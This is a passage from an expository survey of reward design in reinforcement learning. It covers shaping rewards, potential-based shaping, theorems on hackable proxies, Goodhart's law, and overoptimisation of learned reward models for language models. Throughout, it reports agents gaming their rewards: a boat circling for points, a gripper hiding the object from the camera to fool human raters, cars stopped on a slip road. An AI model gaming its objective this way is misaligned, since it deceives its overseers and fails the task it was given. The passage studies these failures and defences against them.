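Unlike simulations, real markets provide only one history. Over Karzanov and colleagues' nine years of test data, the regret agents beat the benchmark by an average of about 1.4 percentage points a year. If the yearly gap between two such portfolios has a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error over nine years is 4/√9, or about 1.3 points, so a lead of this size could easily be luck. Training 20 agents does not solve this, because all 20 are tested on the same nine years. Karzanov and colleagues also created artificial training histories by rearranging long blocks of real data, which gave the agents more variety but no new kinds of crisis.

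Training itself adds noise. Hêche and colleagues report a single result for each agent in each test. In the last of their four tests, four closely related versions of DQN with the same reward had profits of −4, 656, 1,028 and 1,493. A difference of that size between agents trained with different rewards would mean little without repeated runs. Liu and Yang reduced the noise by averaging five seeds into one portfolio, but this also hides how much the seeds differed.

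The scale of the reward can also affect the result. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can make the updates to a neural network much larger. In the earlier example, the differential Sharpe ratio gave rewards as high as 12.8, while the log returns for the same portfolio were at most about 0.1. Training settings that suit one reward may not suit the other. Some methods correct for this, as Karzanov and colleagues did by normalising PPO's estimates of how much better each action was than expected. Without such a correction, a fair comparison requires rescaling each reward and tuning the settings for it separately.

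Trading costs can change which reward looks best, because some rewards encourage more trading than others. Hêche and colleagues assumed that trading was free. Karzanov and colleagues found that charging full costs from the start of training often produced agents that never changed their holdings or did badly on new data, so they raised the costs gradually. They suggest that the differential Sharpe and drawdown agents earned less partly because those rewards ignore costs. If so, the comparison partly reflects costs rather than attitudes to risk. Even in the regret reward's formula, costs affect only the oracle's choice, so the agent isn't charged directly for its own trades.

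Researchers often choose a reward after seeing how several perform. Hêche and colleagues kept the Sharpe-based reward because profit alone had failed, and Karzanov and colleagues dropped the version of regret that did not work on unseen data. This is a sensible way to build a trading agent, but it makes the chosen reward look better than it is if the same data also serve as the test. Suppose a researcher tries five equally good rewards on nine years of data, and the estimated annual returns have independent errors with a standard error of 1.3 points. On average, the best of the five will appear to earn about 1.5 points a year more than it really does, which is more than the regret agents' lead over the benchmark.

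## Intermediate rewards and agents that collect them without doing the task

Most of the trading agents in the previous section received a reward at every step, because a portfolio has a value every day. Many other tasks have no similar quantity to measure along the way. For a robot stacking one brick on another, the obvious reward is 1 for a finished stack and 0 for everything else, and an agent that starts by acting at random may never receive the 1. If success requires ten correct choices in a row, each from four possible actions, a random agent will succeed about once in a million attempts.

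Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. When rewarded only for success, the arm learned to grasp a brick, and separately to stack a brick already in its hand, but it never learned the whole task. They therefore added rewards for partial progress.

| Stage | Reward at each step |
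|---|---|
| Fingers approaching or reaching the first brick | up to 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Held brick approaching the second brick | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

With rewards only for grasping and stacking, the arm slowly learned to grasp but did not learn to stack. Adding a reward for reaching the brick helped it learn to grasp sooner, but it learned to stack only with the full set of rewards.

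### When pacing earns more than arriving

Intermediate rewards can also stop an agent from finishing. In the five-cell corridor, suppose the designer keeps γ = 0.9 and the prize of 1 at the right exit, and adds a bonus of 1 for every step to the right. Steps to the left give a reward of 0.

An agent that starts in cell 2 and walks straight out gets a return of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. An agent that paces between cells 2 and 3 forever gets 1 on every other step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, so the best policy is now never to leave.

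A bigger prize would bring the agent out again, but how big it must be depends on the discount factor γ. The prize has to exceed about 3.7 if γ is 0.9, and about 49 if γ is 0.99. Without discounting, no prize is big enough. Klassen's (2016) talk *Policy invariance under reward transformations* gives an undiscounted example in which each move carries a penalty of 1, reaching the goal earns 100 and each forward move earns a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back earn a net 1, so an agent can earn more than 100 by pacing for long enough.

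### Potential-based shaping

Klassen was presenting a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), from the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which identifies a kind of bonus that never changes the best policy. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. This might be a guess at how close the state is to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

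F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, we can add up the discounted bonuses over three moves, from s₀ to s₃:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After n moves, the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the run never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. It is also zero when a run ends, if the designer gives every end state a potential of zero.

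In both cases the bonuses change the return by −Φ(s₀). The agent can't affect where it started, so every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, and the ranking of all policies stays the same. This is a stronger result than the theorem guarantees, and it meets the strict standard that Bowling and colleagues set for expressing a goal.

The table applies this to the corridor, using each cell's number as its potential and 0 for both exits. The agent starts in cell 2.

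| Behaviour | Prize only | Prize and 1 per step right | Prize and potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk right and leave | **0.9** | 2.8 | **−1.1** |
| Step left, then walk right and leave | 0.729 | 3.17 | −1.27 |
| Pace between cells 2 and 3 forever | 0 | **5.26** | −2 |
| Leave by the left exit | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Every figure in the last column is 2 lower than the figure for the prize alone, because the agent starts in a cell with a potential of 2. With the simple bonus, an agent that takes a pointless step left before leaving gets a higher return, because it then takes three steps right instead of two and earns a bonus for each.

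If the designer forgot the factor γ in the formula and gave the agent a reward of 1 for each step right and −1 for each step left, each lap would still produce a small net reward, because the penalty comes one step after the bonus and γ reduces its size to 0.9.

The potential of the end states matters too. If the designer gave the left exit a potential of 4, an agent in cell 1 would gain 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 by leaving through it, and would give up the prize. Without discounting, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state.

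Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus that is not potential-based can change the best policy in some environment. The undiscounted case shows why. If all routes between any two given states have the same total bonus, the designer can define each state's potential as the total collected on the way there from some fixed state, which makes the bonuses potential-based. So if the bonuses are not potential-based, two routes between the same states must have different totals, say by 0.1. Someone can then build an environment in which the route with the smaller bonus earns 0.05 more true reward, and the agent will take the other route.

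The converse still allows other bonuses to be harmless in some environments. The penalty of 0.1 per move, for example, left the best policy unchanged in the five-cell corridor, though not in a longer one. But a designer who uses such a bonus needs to know something about the environment to be sure it is safe.

### What a good potential looks like

Any potential preserves the best policy, but some make it much easier to learn. Klassen notes that the ideal potential of a state is its value under the best policy. In the corridor these values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If they are used as potentials, every step to the right, including the last, earns a total of 0, and every step to the left earns less than 0. The agent can therefore recognise a mistake without waiting to see whether it reaches the prize.

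A designer who already knew these values would have little need for reinforcement learning, so in practice the potential is an estimate. In one of the original experiments, the agent had to cross a square grid to the opposite corner. Each step gave a reward of −1, and each attempted move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. The potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. A state ten squares away had a potential of −12.5, based on a rough estimate that the agent needed 12.5 more steps.

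In another, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was

−t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of flags collected and t is a guess at how long the task takes. If t is 40, the potential rises from −36 to −28 when the agent picks up the first flag, so it gets a bonus of 8. It can't collect that bonus again by returning to the flag, because the state records which flags it already has. Ng and colleagues report that such potentials can substantially reduce learning time.

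A bad potential can slow learning down. With the cell numbers as potentials, leaving the corridor from cell 3 earns 1 − 3 = −2, and stepping back to cell 2 earns −1.2. An agent whose estimates all start at 0 will at first prefer to step back, and must learn that doing so only means returning to cell 3 later.

Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, including Q-learning with a table, an agent that receives potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as an agent that gets no bonuses but starts with the potentials as its estimates of value. The potentials are therefore the designer's initial guess, which experience can correct. A bonus for every step to the right is different, because the agent keeps receiving it however much it learns.

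Murphy mentions two extensions. The first lets the potential depend on the action as well as the state, so the designer can recommend particular moves. When the bonuses are summed, the potential of the agent's first action is left over. The agent controls that action, so it has to correct for the leftover potential when it chooses. The second extension learns a weight for the bonus in each situation, based on how well the agent does on the original task, and can reduce bonuses that prove unhelpful.

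### Four recorded cases

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known case of an agent collecting its bonus without reaching the goal. The agent was meant to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a particular place. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. This is the corridor problem in two dimensions, since the agent earned rewards on one half of each circle and lost nothing on the other. With a potential that rose as the bicycle got nearer to the goal, the agent would have lost on the second half what it earned on the first.

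OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) described an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The reward was the game's score, which players raise by hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race quickly. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but it scored 20% more than human players on average.

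*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. This is correct, but putting the target rewards into potential form would not have fixed the problem by itself. The game did not directly reward progress round the course, so there was little for the bonuses to be added to. If the targets had been the only source of reward, potential-based bonuses would have given every policy the same return, and the agent would have had no reason to prefer one policy to another. The designer would also have had to write a reward for finishing first.

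While Popov and colleagues were designing the rewards for the Lego-stacking arm, it sometimes gripped the brick in a way that was no use for stacking. At other times it kept hold of the brick, because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began. With values like those in the table of stages, an arm that holds a brick above the other one gets up to 0.5 at each step. It loses that reward briefly when it lets go, before it can get 1, and a learner that has never completed a stack has experienced only the drop in reward.

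In the most quoted failure, the arm was supposed to lift the brick but flipped it over instead. Popov and colleagues explain that they had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues describe the reward slightly differently, as the height of the brick's bottom face when the arm was not touching the brick. Flipping the brick raises its bottom face without stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues add that a fuller description of success would require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

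Popov and colleagues also found a way to train agents without the intermediate rewards. They started each training run at a random point along a successful attempt by an already trained controller, so the arm was often only a few moves from success. The reward for a finished stack was then enough, and every agent learned the task within a million steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. But the method requires a controller or a person who can already do the task.

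In the fourth case, the reward was learned from people instead of written by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), on joint work with DeepMind, describes the method. A person watches two short clips and picks the one closer to the intended behaviour, and the system looks for a reward that explains these choices. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp in the video. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

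The method still had a clear advantage over writing a reward by hand. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers spent two hours writing their own reward for the backflip, and the resulting backflip was less elegant. A person may recognise a good backflip more easily than they can describe one, but the agent then learns whatever looks good to that person.

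A trained model can also score the agent's behavior. Murphy describes MineCLIP, a 2022 system for the video game Minecraft that was trained on many videos with matching text. It scores how well the last few frames of play fit a goal written in words, such as shearing a sheep to obtain wool, so the designer doesn't have to write a separate reward for each goal. An agent might still learn to produce frames that merely look right, as the gripper did.

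Krakovna started a list of such cases, introduced in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, that had grown to about 60 by April 2020. Specification gaming is close in meaning to reward hacking. One entry is a simulated robot that was meant to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The failures on the list are varied, but it can't show how common they are because people submit striking cases and seldom report rewards that worked.

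### How people write rewards for self-driving cars

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) is a better guide to ordinary practice. It reviews 19 published papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars and examines 10 of them closely, usually with help from the researchers who wrote them.

At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping. They rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight or not changing lanes. These are often good habits, but a car that avoids changing lanes may also fail to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 closely. None of the eight separated its shaping rewards from its true objective or discussed whether the shaping could change the best policy.

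Knox and colleagues then compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Nine of the papers gave enough detail to calculate both returns, and in seven of them the trip that crashed had the higher return, presumably because the car had already collected enough reward for progress to outweigh the penalty.

The other two did little better on a harder test, which uses the break-even gambles from the continuity axiom. Suppose a successful trip of 1 km is worth 10, staying parked is worth 0, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway is worth −90. Driving and staying parked are equally good when the car completes nine trips for every crash, since 9 × 10 = 90. This works out to one crash every 9.5 km, so a car that crashes less often than that should drive.

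None of the nine rewards required a car to crash less often than drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States, whose crash rate Knox and colleagues estimated. Under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as those drivers and still be acceptable. The estimate is rough, and the calculations ignore discounting, which nearly all the papers used. One of the papers was about a racing video game, where crashes matter less. But the gap is large enough that the comparison would hold even if the figures were far off.

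The designers had a practical reason to be lenient. In the example, setting the standard at 100,000 km per crash would require a crash penalty of about a million. With a penalty that large, an agent that still drives badly would learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper size as the agent gets better, so that the final reward expresses what the designer wants.

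The simulator highway-env follows a simpler approach. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation page *Rewards*, the developers do not reward a car for keeping a safe distance. They want the agent to discover that distance is useful because the car in front might brake at any time.

Eight of the research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained an agent, and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied with the agent's behaviour. This probably explains why none of the cars drove in circles like the bicycle. A designer would notice the circling at once and change the reward, but might miss a flaw that shows up only on other roads or after longer training.

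Knox and colleagues recommend a more systematic check for such flaws. The designer takes a recorded run that contains some bad behaviour, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and compares the returns of the two runs. If the bad run has the higher return, the reward function is flawed, and more training will not help.

### What happens when experts tune a reward

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. Their experiments used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its true objective is to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible.

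Each reward in this study is a set of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents met the true objective. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

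This is partly unsurprising, because changing the discount factor can change which policy is best under a given reward. A second, more informative comparison used four learning algorithms and 107 rewards written by people. All the rewards had the right best policy in the easier layouts, but their rankings under different algorithms were still mostly unrelated, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. With one reward, the agent spent about 232,000 steps without hunger over all of training when it used DDQN, but only 107 when it used A2C. A reward that works well with one algorithm may therefore be nearly useless with another, even if it describes the task correctly.

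Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people an hour each to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. They call the participants experts, although 29 of them were students and a course in reinforcement learning was enough to qualify. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger, but 97% of the participants added shaping.

The analysis counted participants as overfitting if their final reward did clearly worse than another they had tried, with at least one of three standard algorithms. 15 of 22 participants (68%) met this definition. Someone who picked a final reward at random would often meet it too, because participants tried about four rewards each and the best reward for one algorithm is often not the best for another. The figure is therefore good evidence that the chosen rewards did not carry over between algorithms, but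 weaker evidence that participants had tuned them to their own algorithm.

More seriously, 53% of the submitted rewards did not express the task. Most of them worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite corners. Usually, participants had rated how good each situation was and forgotten that the agent would add up the ratings. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Each number looks sensible by itself, but the best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat, because an agent that stays at the water collects 0.3 again and again, while a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 per step.

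Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them said it was a mistake to give a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. But the reward function that Booth and colleagues report for this participant gives 0.5 for exactly that situation, and it fails when the food and water are in opposite corners.

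## Why optimising an imperfect reward can make results worse

Most of the flawed rewards in the previous section ranked many behaviours correctly. They caused problems because they ranked a few wrongly, and an agent may find those few only after a lot of training. Suppose a boat-racing agent has three possible policies.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True objective |
|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 0 | 0 |
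| Finish the race | 10 | 10 |
| Circle for points | 12 | 1 |

Until the agent discovers circling, a higher proxy reward always means a higher score on the true objective. Once it starts circling, as OpenAI's boat did, it gains 2 more points of proxy reward but loses 9 points on the true objective. A designer who checked only the early part of training would see nothing wrong. Even across all three policies, the two scores have a positive correlation of 0.44.

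### Which proxies are safe to optimise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if a change of policy can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. The boat's switch from finishing to circling is such a change, and the proxy would be unhackable if the boat could not circle.

Two kinds of proxy are always unhackable. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same return, so no change raises it. An equivalent proxy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that there are no others if the agent can use any stochastic policy. (Their abstract mentions only the trivial kind, but the theorem allows both.)

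For example, suppose a slow finish, with a proxy reward of 6 and a true value of 5, replaces circling. Both scores now rank the fast finish highest, the slow finish second and staying idle last. But the agent could also toss a biased coin before the race, finishing fast with probability 0.55 and otherwise staying idle. This policy averages 5.5 on both scores. Switching from the coin toss to the slow finish raises the proxy from 5.5 to 6 and lowers the true value from 5.5 to 5, so the proxy is hackable. Such switches are impossible only if each policy is worth the same mixture of the best and worst policies under both rewards, which makes the rewards equivalent.

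The agent has to remember the result of that coin toss, so the argument doesn't cover policies that depend only on the current state. For those policies, the proof relies on returns being linear in the policy's discounted visit counts. If two non-trivial rewards are not equivalent, some small change in the visit counts raises one return and lowers the other. An agent that can adjust all its action probabilities freely can make that change. This remains true even if we consider only policies that are close to the best under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

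The theorem need not hold when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. But the first proxy is unhackable only if the robot cannot randomise. Cleaning just the kitchen for certain is truly worth 1 and earns no proxy reward, while cleaning just the attic with probability 0.9 has an expected value of 0.9 under both rewards, so the proxy favours the worse policy.

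The paper also claims that every finite list with at least two different behaviours has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The original claim fails, for example, when the list contains only idling, finishing and a coin toss between them, because any non-trivial reward ranks the three either in the true order or in reverse.

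The same paper extends the impossibility result to agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment. Unless the model is trivial or ranks all policies in the same order as the real environment, some change of policy will improve results in the model but worsen them in reality. With models, even restricting the agent to a finite set of policies does not always prevent this. But the paper shows that an agent can avoid mistakes above a chosen size if it plans over a short enough horizon.

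These theorems set a very high standard. In the coin example, the harmful switch loses only half a point, but it counts as much as one that loses a thousand. A proxy for washing dishes would also be hackable if the robot could solve climate change instead, because solving climate change has a low proxy reward and a high true value. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that training would hardly ever find such a policy, and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. They still recommend using learned rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and then checking the policy before deploying it. Their advice seems right, but a designer can't judge from the theorems alone how likely or how serious a failure is.

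### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why the true return often rises and then falls as training on a proxy reward continues.

Each policy can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The points for all policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is an arrow in the direction in which its return rises fastest. The angle between two arrows is 0° when the rewards rank all policies alike. If the angle is below 90°, following the proxy's arrow from a point inside the solid also raises the true return. But training eventually reaches a face and then has to move along it in a direction that still raises the proxy return, which may lower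 the true return.

For example, suppose a boat makes half its decisions in open water and half near a target. In open water it can speed up or drift, and near a target it can swerve to hit it or stay on course. Speeding up is worth 8 under both the proxy reward and the true objective. Swerving is worth 4 under the proxy but −4 under the true objective, and the other actions are worth 0 under both. The boat starts by choosing at random.

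| Stage of training | Chance of speeding up | Chance of swerving | Proxy reward | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 6 | 2 |
| First face | 100% | 75% | 11 | 5 |
| End | 100% | 100% | 12 | 4 |

In the first stage the boat learns both to speed up and to swerve, and the benefit of speeding up outweighs the harm from swerving. After that it can't speed up any more often, so it can only gain more proxy reward by swerving more.

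Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to decide when to stop training. The designer supplies an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy gained per unit of change in the visit counts drops below sin θ times its initial rate, before any face was in the way. In the example, the angle is 53° and its sine is 0.8. The rate drops to 45% of its initial value at the first face, so training stops there with a true value of 5.

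The rule works only if the limit is correct. A designer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 20°, which has a sine of 0.34, would let training continue and end with 4. The rule is also pessimistic, so it can stop training too early. If hitting targets really was worth 4, a designer who allowed for an angle of 53° would stop at 11 when the boat could have reached 12.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the explanation and the rule on small grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They drew pairs of rewards at random and blended them to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true return fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of the experiments. Early stopping prevented the fall every time, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. Because people don't choose rewards at random, the 19.3% doesn't estimate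 how often designers will see this problem. The loss from early stopping is the more useful result, because it occurred even though the researchers supplied the correct angle, which a designer would have to guess.

### More capable agents and sudden changes

An earlier set of experiments, by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used more realistic tasks. Their agents controlled cars in a traffic simulator, set social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic, gave insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, and played the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine flawed proxies of three kinds:

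- Misweighting: the proxy includes the right concerns but gives one of them the wrong weight, such as too small a penalty for acceleration.
- Wrong concept ("ontological"): the proxy measures something else in place of the true concern, such as average speed in place of commuting time.
- Wrong scope: the proxy covers only part of the area that matters, such as speeds near one junction.

Making the agents more capable, mostly by enlarging their neural networks, lowered the true return for five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases, it dropped suddenly at a certain network size as the agent switched to a different strategy.

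In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway and was rewarded for a high average speed across all cars. Smaller networks learned to merge smoothly, but larger ones learned to stop their cars on the slip road so that traffic on the motorway never had to slow down. For example, if merging slows 20 cars from 60 to 55 km/h and the merging car also travels at 55, the average speed is 55 km/h. If the merging car stops instead, the average is 20 × 60/21, or about 57 km/h, but its passengers never arrive.

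Pan and colleagues found similar declines when they trained some agents for longer, let them control their cars more precisely, or gave them better data on infections. In most tasks, the proxy and the true return were strongly and positively correlated even when hacking occurred, so a designer can't rely on correlation to rule out hacking. The researchers also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

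The count of five depends partly on what the researchers chose as the true objective. In the insulin task, the larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk, which the proxy rewarded, but the result counts as a failure because the true objective was the expected cost to a patient with little money. In the epidemic task, the larger networks kept both hospital use and restrictions low by acting early, but the true objective included the political damage from imposing rules before people could see the need for them. Some patients and voters would prefer the proxy in these two tasks, whereas the motorway task is a much clearer case of failure.

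A proxy that omits something important can be especially harmful when the agent has limited resources. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that optimising such a proxy can make the true reward arbitrarily low, under certain assumptions about how the benefits and costs of each feature change. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes a related theorem by Wang and Huang, which states that an agent judged on a limited set of measures must under-invest in any kind of quality those measures leave out.

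### Over-optimisation curves

Proxies learned from human comparisons, like the one for the simulated backflip, are also imperfect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model optimises such a proxy. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimised the language model against a small reward model and recorded how the gold model scored its answers.

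They optimised using reinforcement learning and best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model selects the one it scores highest. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the final policy and the original one. The KL divergence is the average, over the final policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the final policy is to give an answer than the original policy was. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, so 1,000 answers give a divergence of only 5.9.

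The gold score, relative to the original policy, followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α describes the initial gain and β how quickly the gain runs out, and their values differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score is 0.90 for the best of 10 answers, 1.25 for the best of 1,000 and 1.16 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

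Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the true score to answers unlike those the reward model had trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may give high scores to answers that are far too long. Random errors in the proxy do not explain the decline. If the errors were independent of the true score, and both followed normal distributions with the same spread, the true score would still rise by half as much as the proxy.

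Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. This differs from what Pan and colleagues found for larger networks, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model.

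Designers often subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward to keep the trained model close to the original. In these experiments the penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the model moved, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without it. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their setup also leaves out errors that arise when people's choices don't reflect what they want.

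*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends these curves to training methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. It finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

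Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they prove that in a simplified model the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

A designer should therefore let K grow in line with log M, since a smaller K wastes some of the data and a larger one adds nothing. Because of the logarithm, extra data helps slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by about 40%.

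Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold score grew with M much as the formula predicts, and far more slowly than M or its square root. With the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the evidence for slow growth.

The theory explains why the gain stops growing, but not why it falls. In the proof that the limit is achievable, the proxy for each answer is the average true reward given all the comparisons. Any policy's expected proxy reward then equals its expected true reward, so further optimisation does no harm. The decline in practice must come from reward models that don't meet this condition. Aouad and colleagues also cite a more pessimistic 2026 result by Henrik Marklund and two colleagues, in which an agent's selection from a very large set of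 outcomes leads to catastrophe with high probability.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that the definition by Skalse and colleagues is too strict to separate good proxies from bad ones. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They call a proxy reasonable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They call it hackable if fully optimising it can give a lower true return than the base policy.

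Whether circling counts as hacking now depends on the boat's base policy. If the base policy finishes the race, circling is hacking, because its true value is 1, not 10. If the base policy stays idle, circling is a small improvement.

Under this definition, Laidlaw and colleagues can prove a lower limit on the true return:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. The χ² divergence measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. Suppose r = 0.8. A policy with a proxy gain of 0.9 and a χ² of 1 has a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375. A policy with a higher proxy gain of 1.1 and a χ² of 4 could have a true loss of up to 0.125. The remedy is therefore to maximise the proxy minus a penalty based on χ².

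This differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways. First, χ² punishes rare behaviour much more heavily. If an agent always does something that the base policy does 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 4.6 and the χ² divergence is 99. Second, the penalty applies to where the agent ends up as well as to its choice of action. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks similar to the base policy at every step, but the patient's glucose eventually leaves the healthy range. (For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two ways of measuring are the same.)

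The table gives the median true return from five training runs. The figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
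| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every agent did worse than its base policy without a penalty and better than it with the χ² penalty. The χ² penalty achieved most of the possible improvement in the glucose task but little of it in the epidemic task. For the chatbot, its advantage over the KL penalty was smaller than the variation between runs.

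These results make all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each one at the strength that gave the best true return. A designer who can't measure the true return has to choose the strength another way. The theorem offers one possible value, but that value depends on r, which the designer also has to estimate from some knowledge of the true reward. The guarantee is also limited to policies that avoid anything the base policy never does, so it can't help an agent discover a completely new and better strategy.

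*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition but corrects the proxy reward with feedback. It proves that optimising the corrected reward does not make the agent perform worse than the reference policy.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

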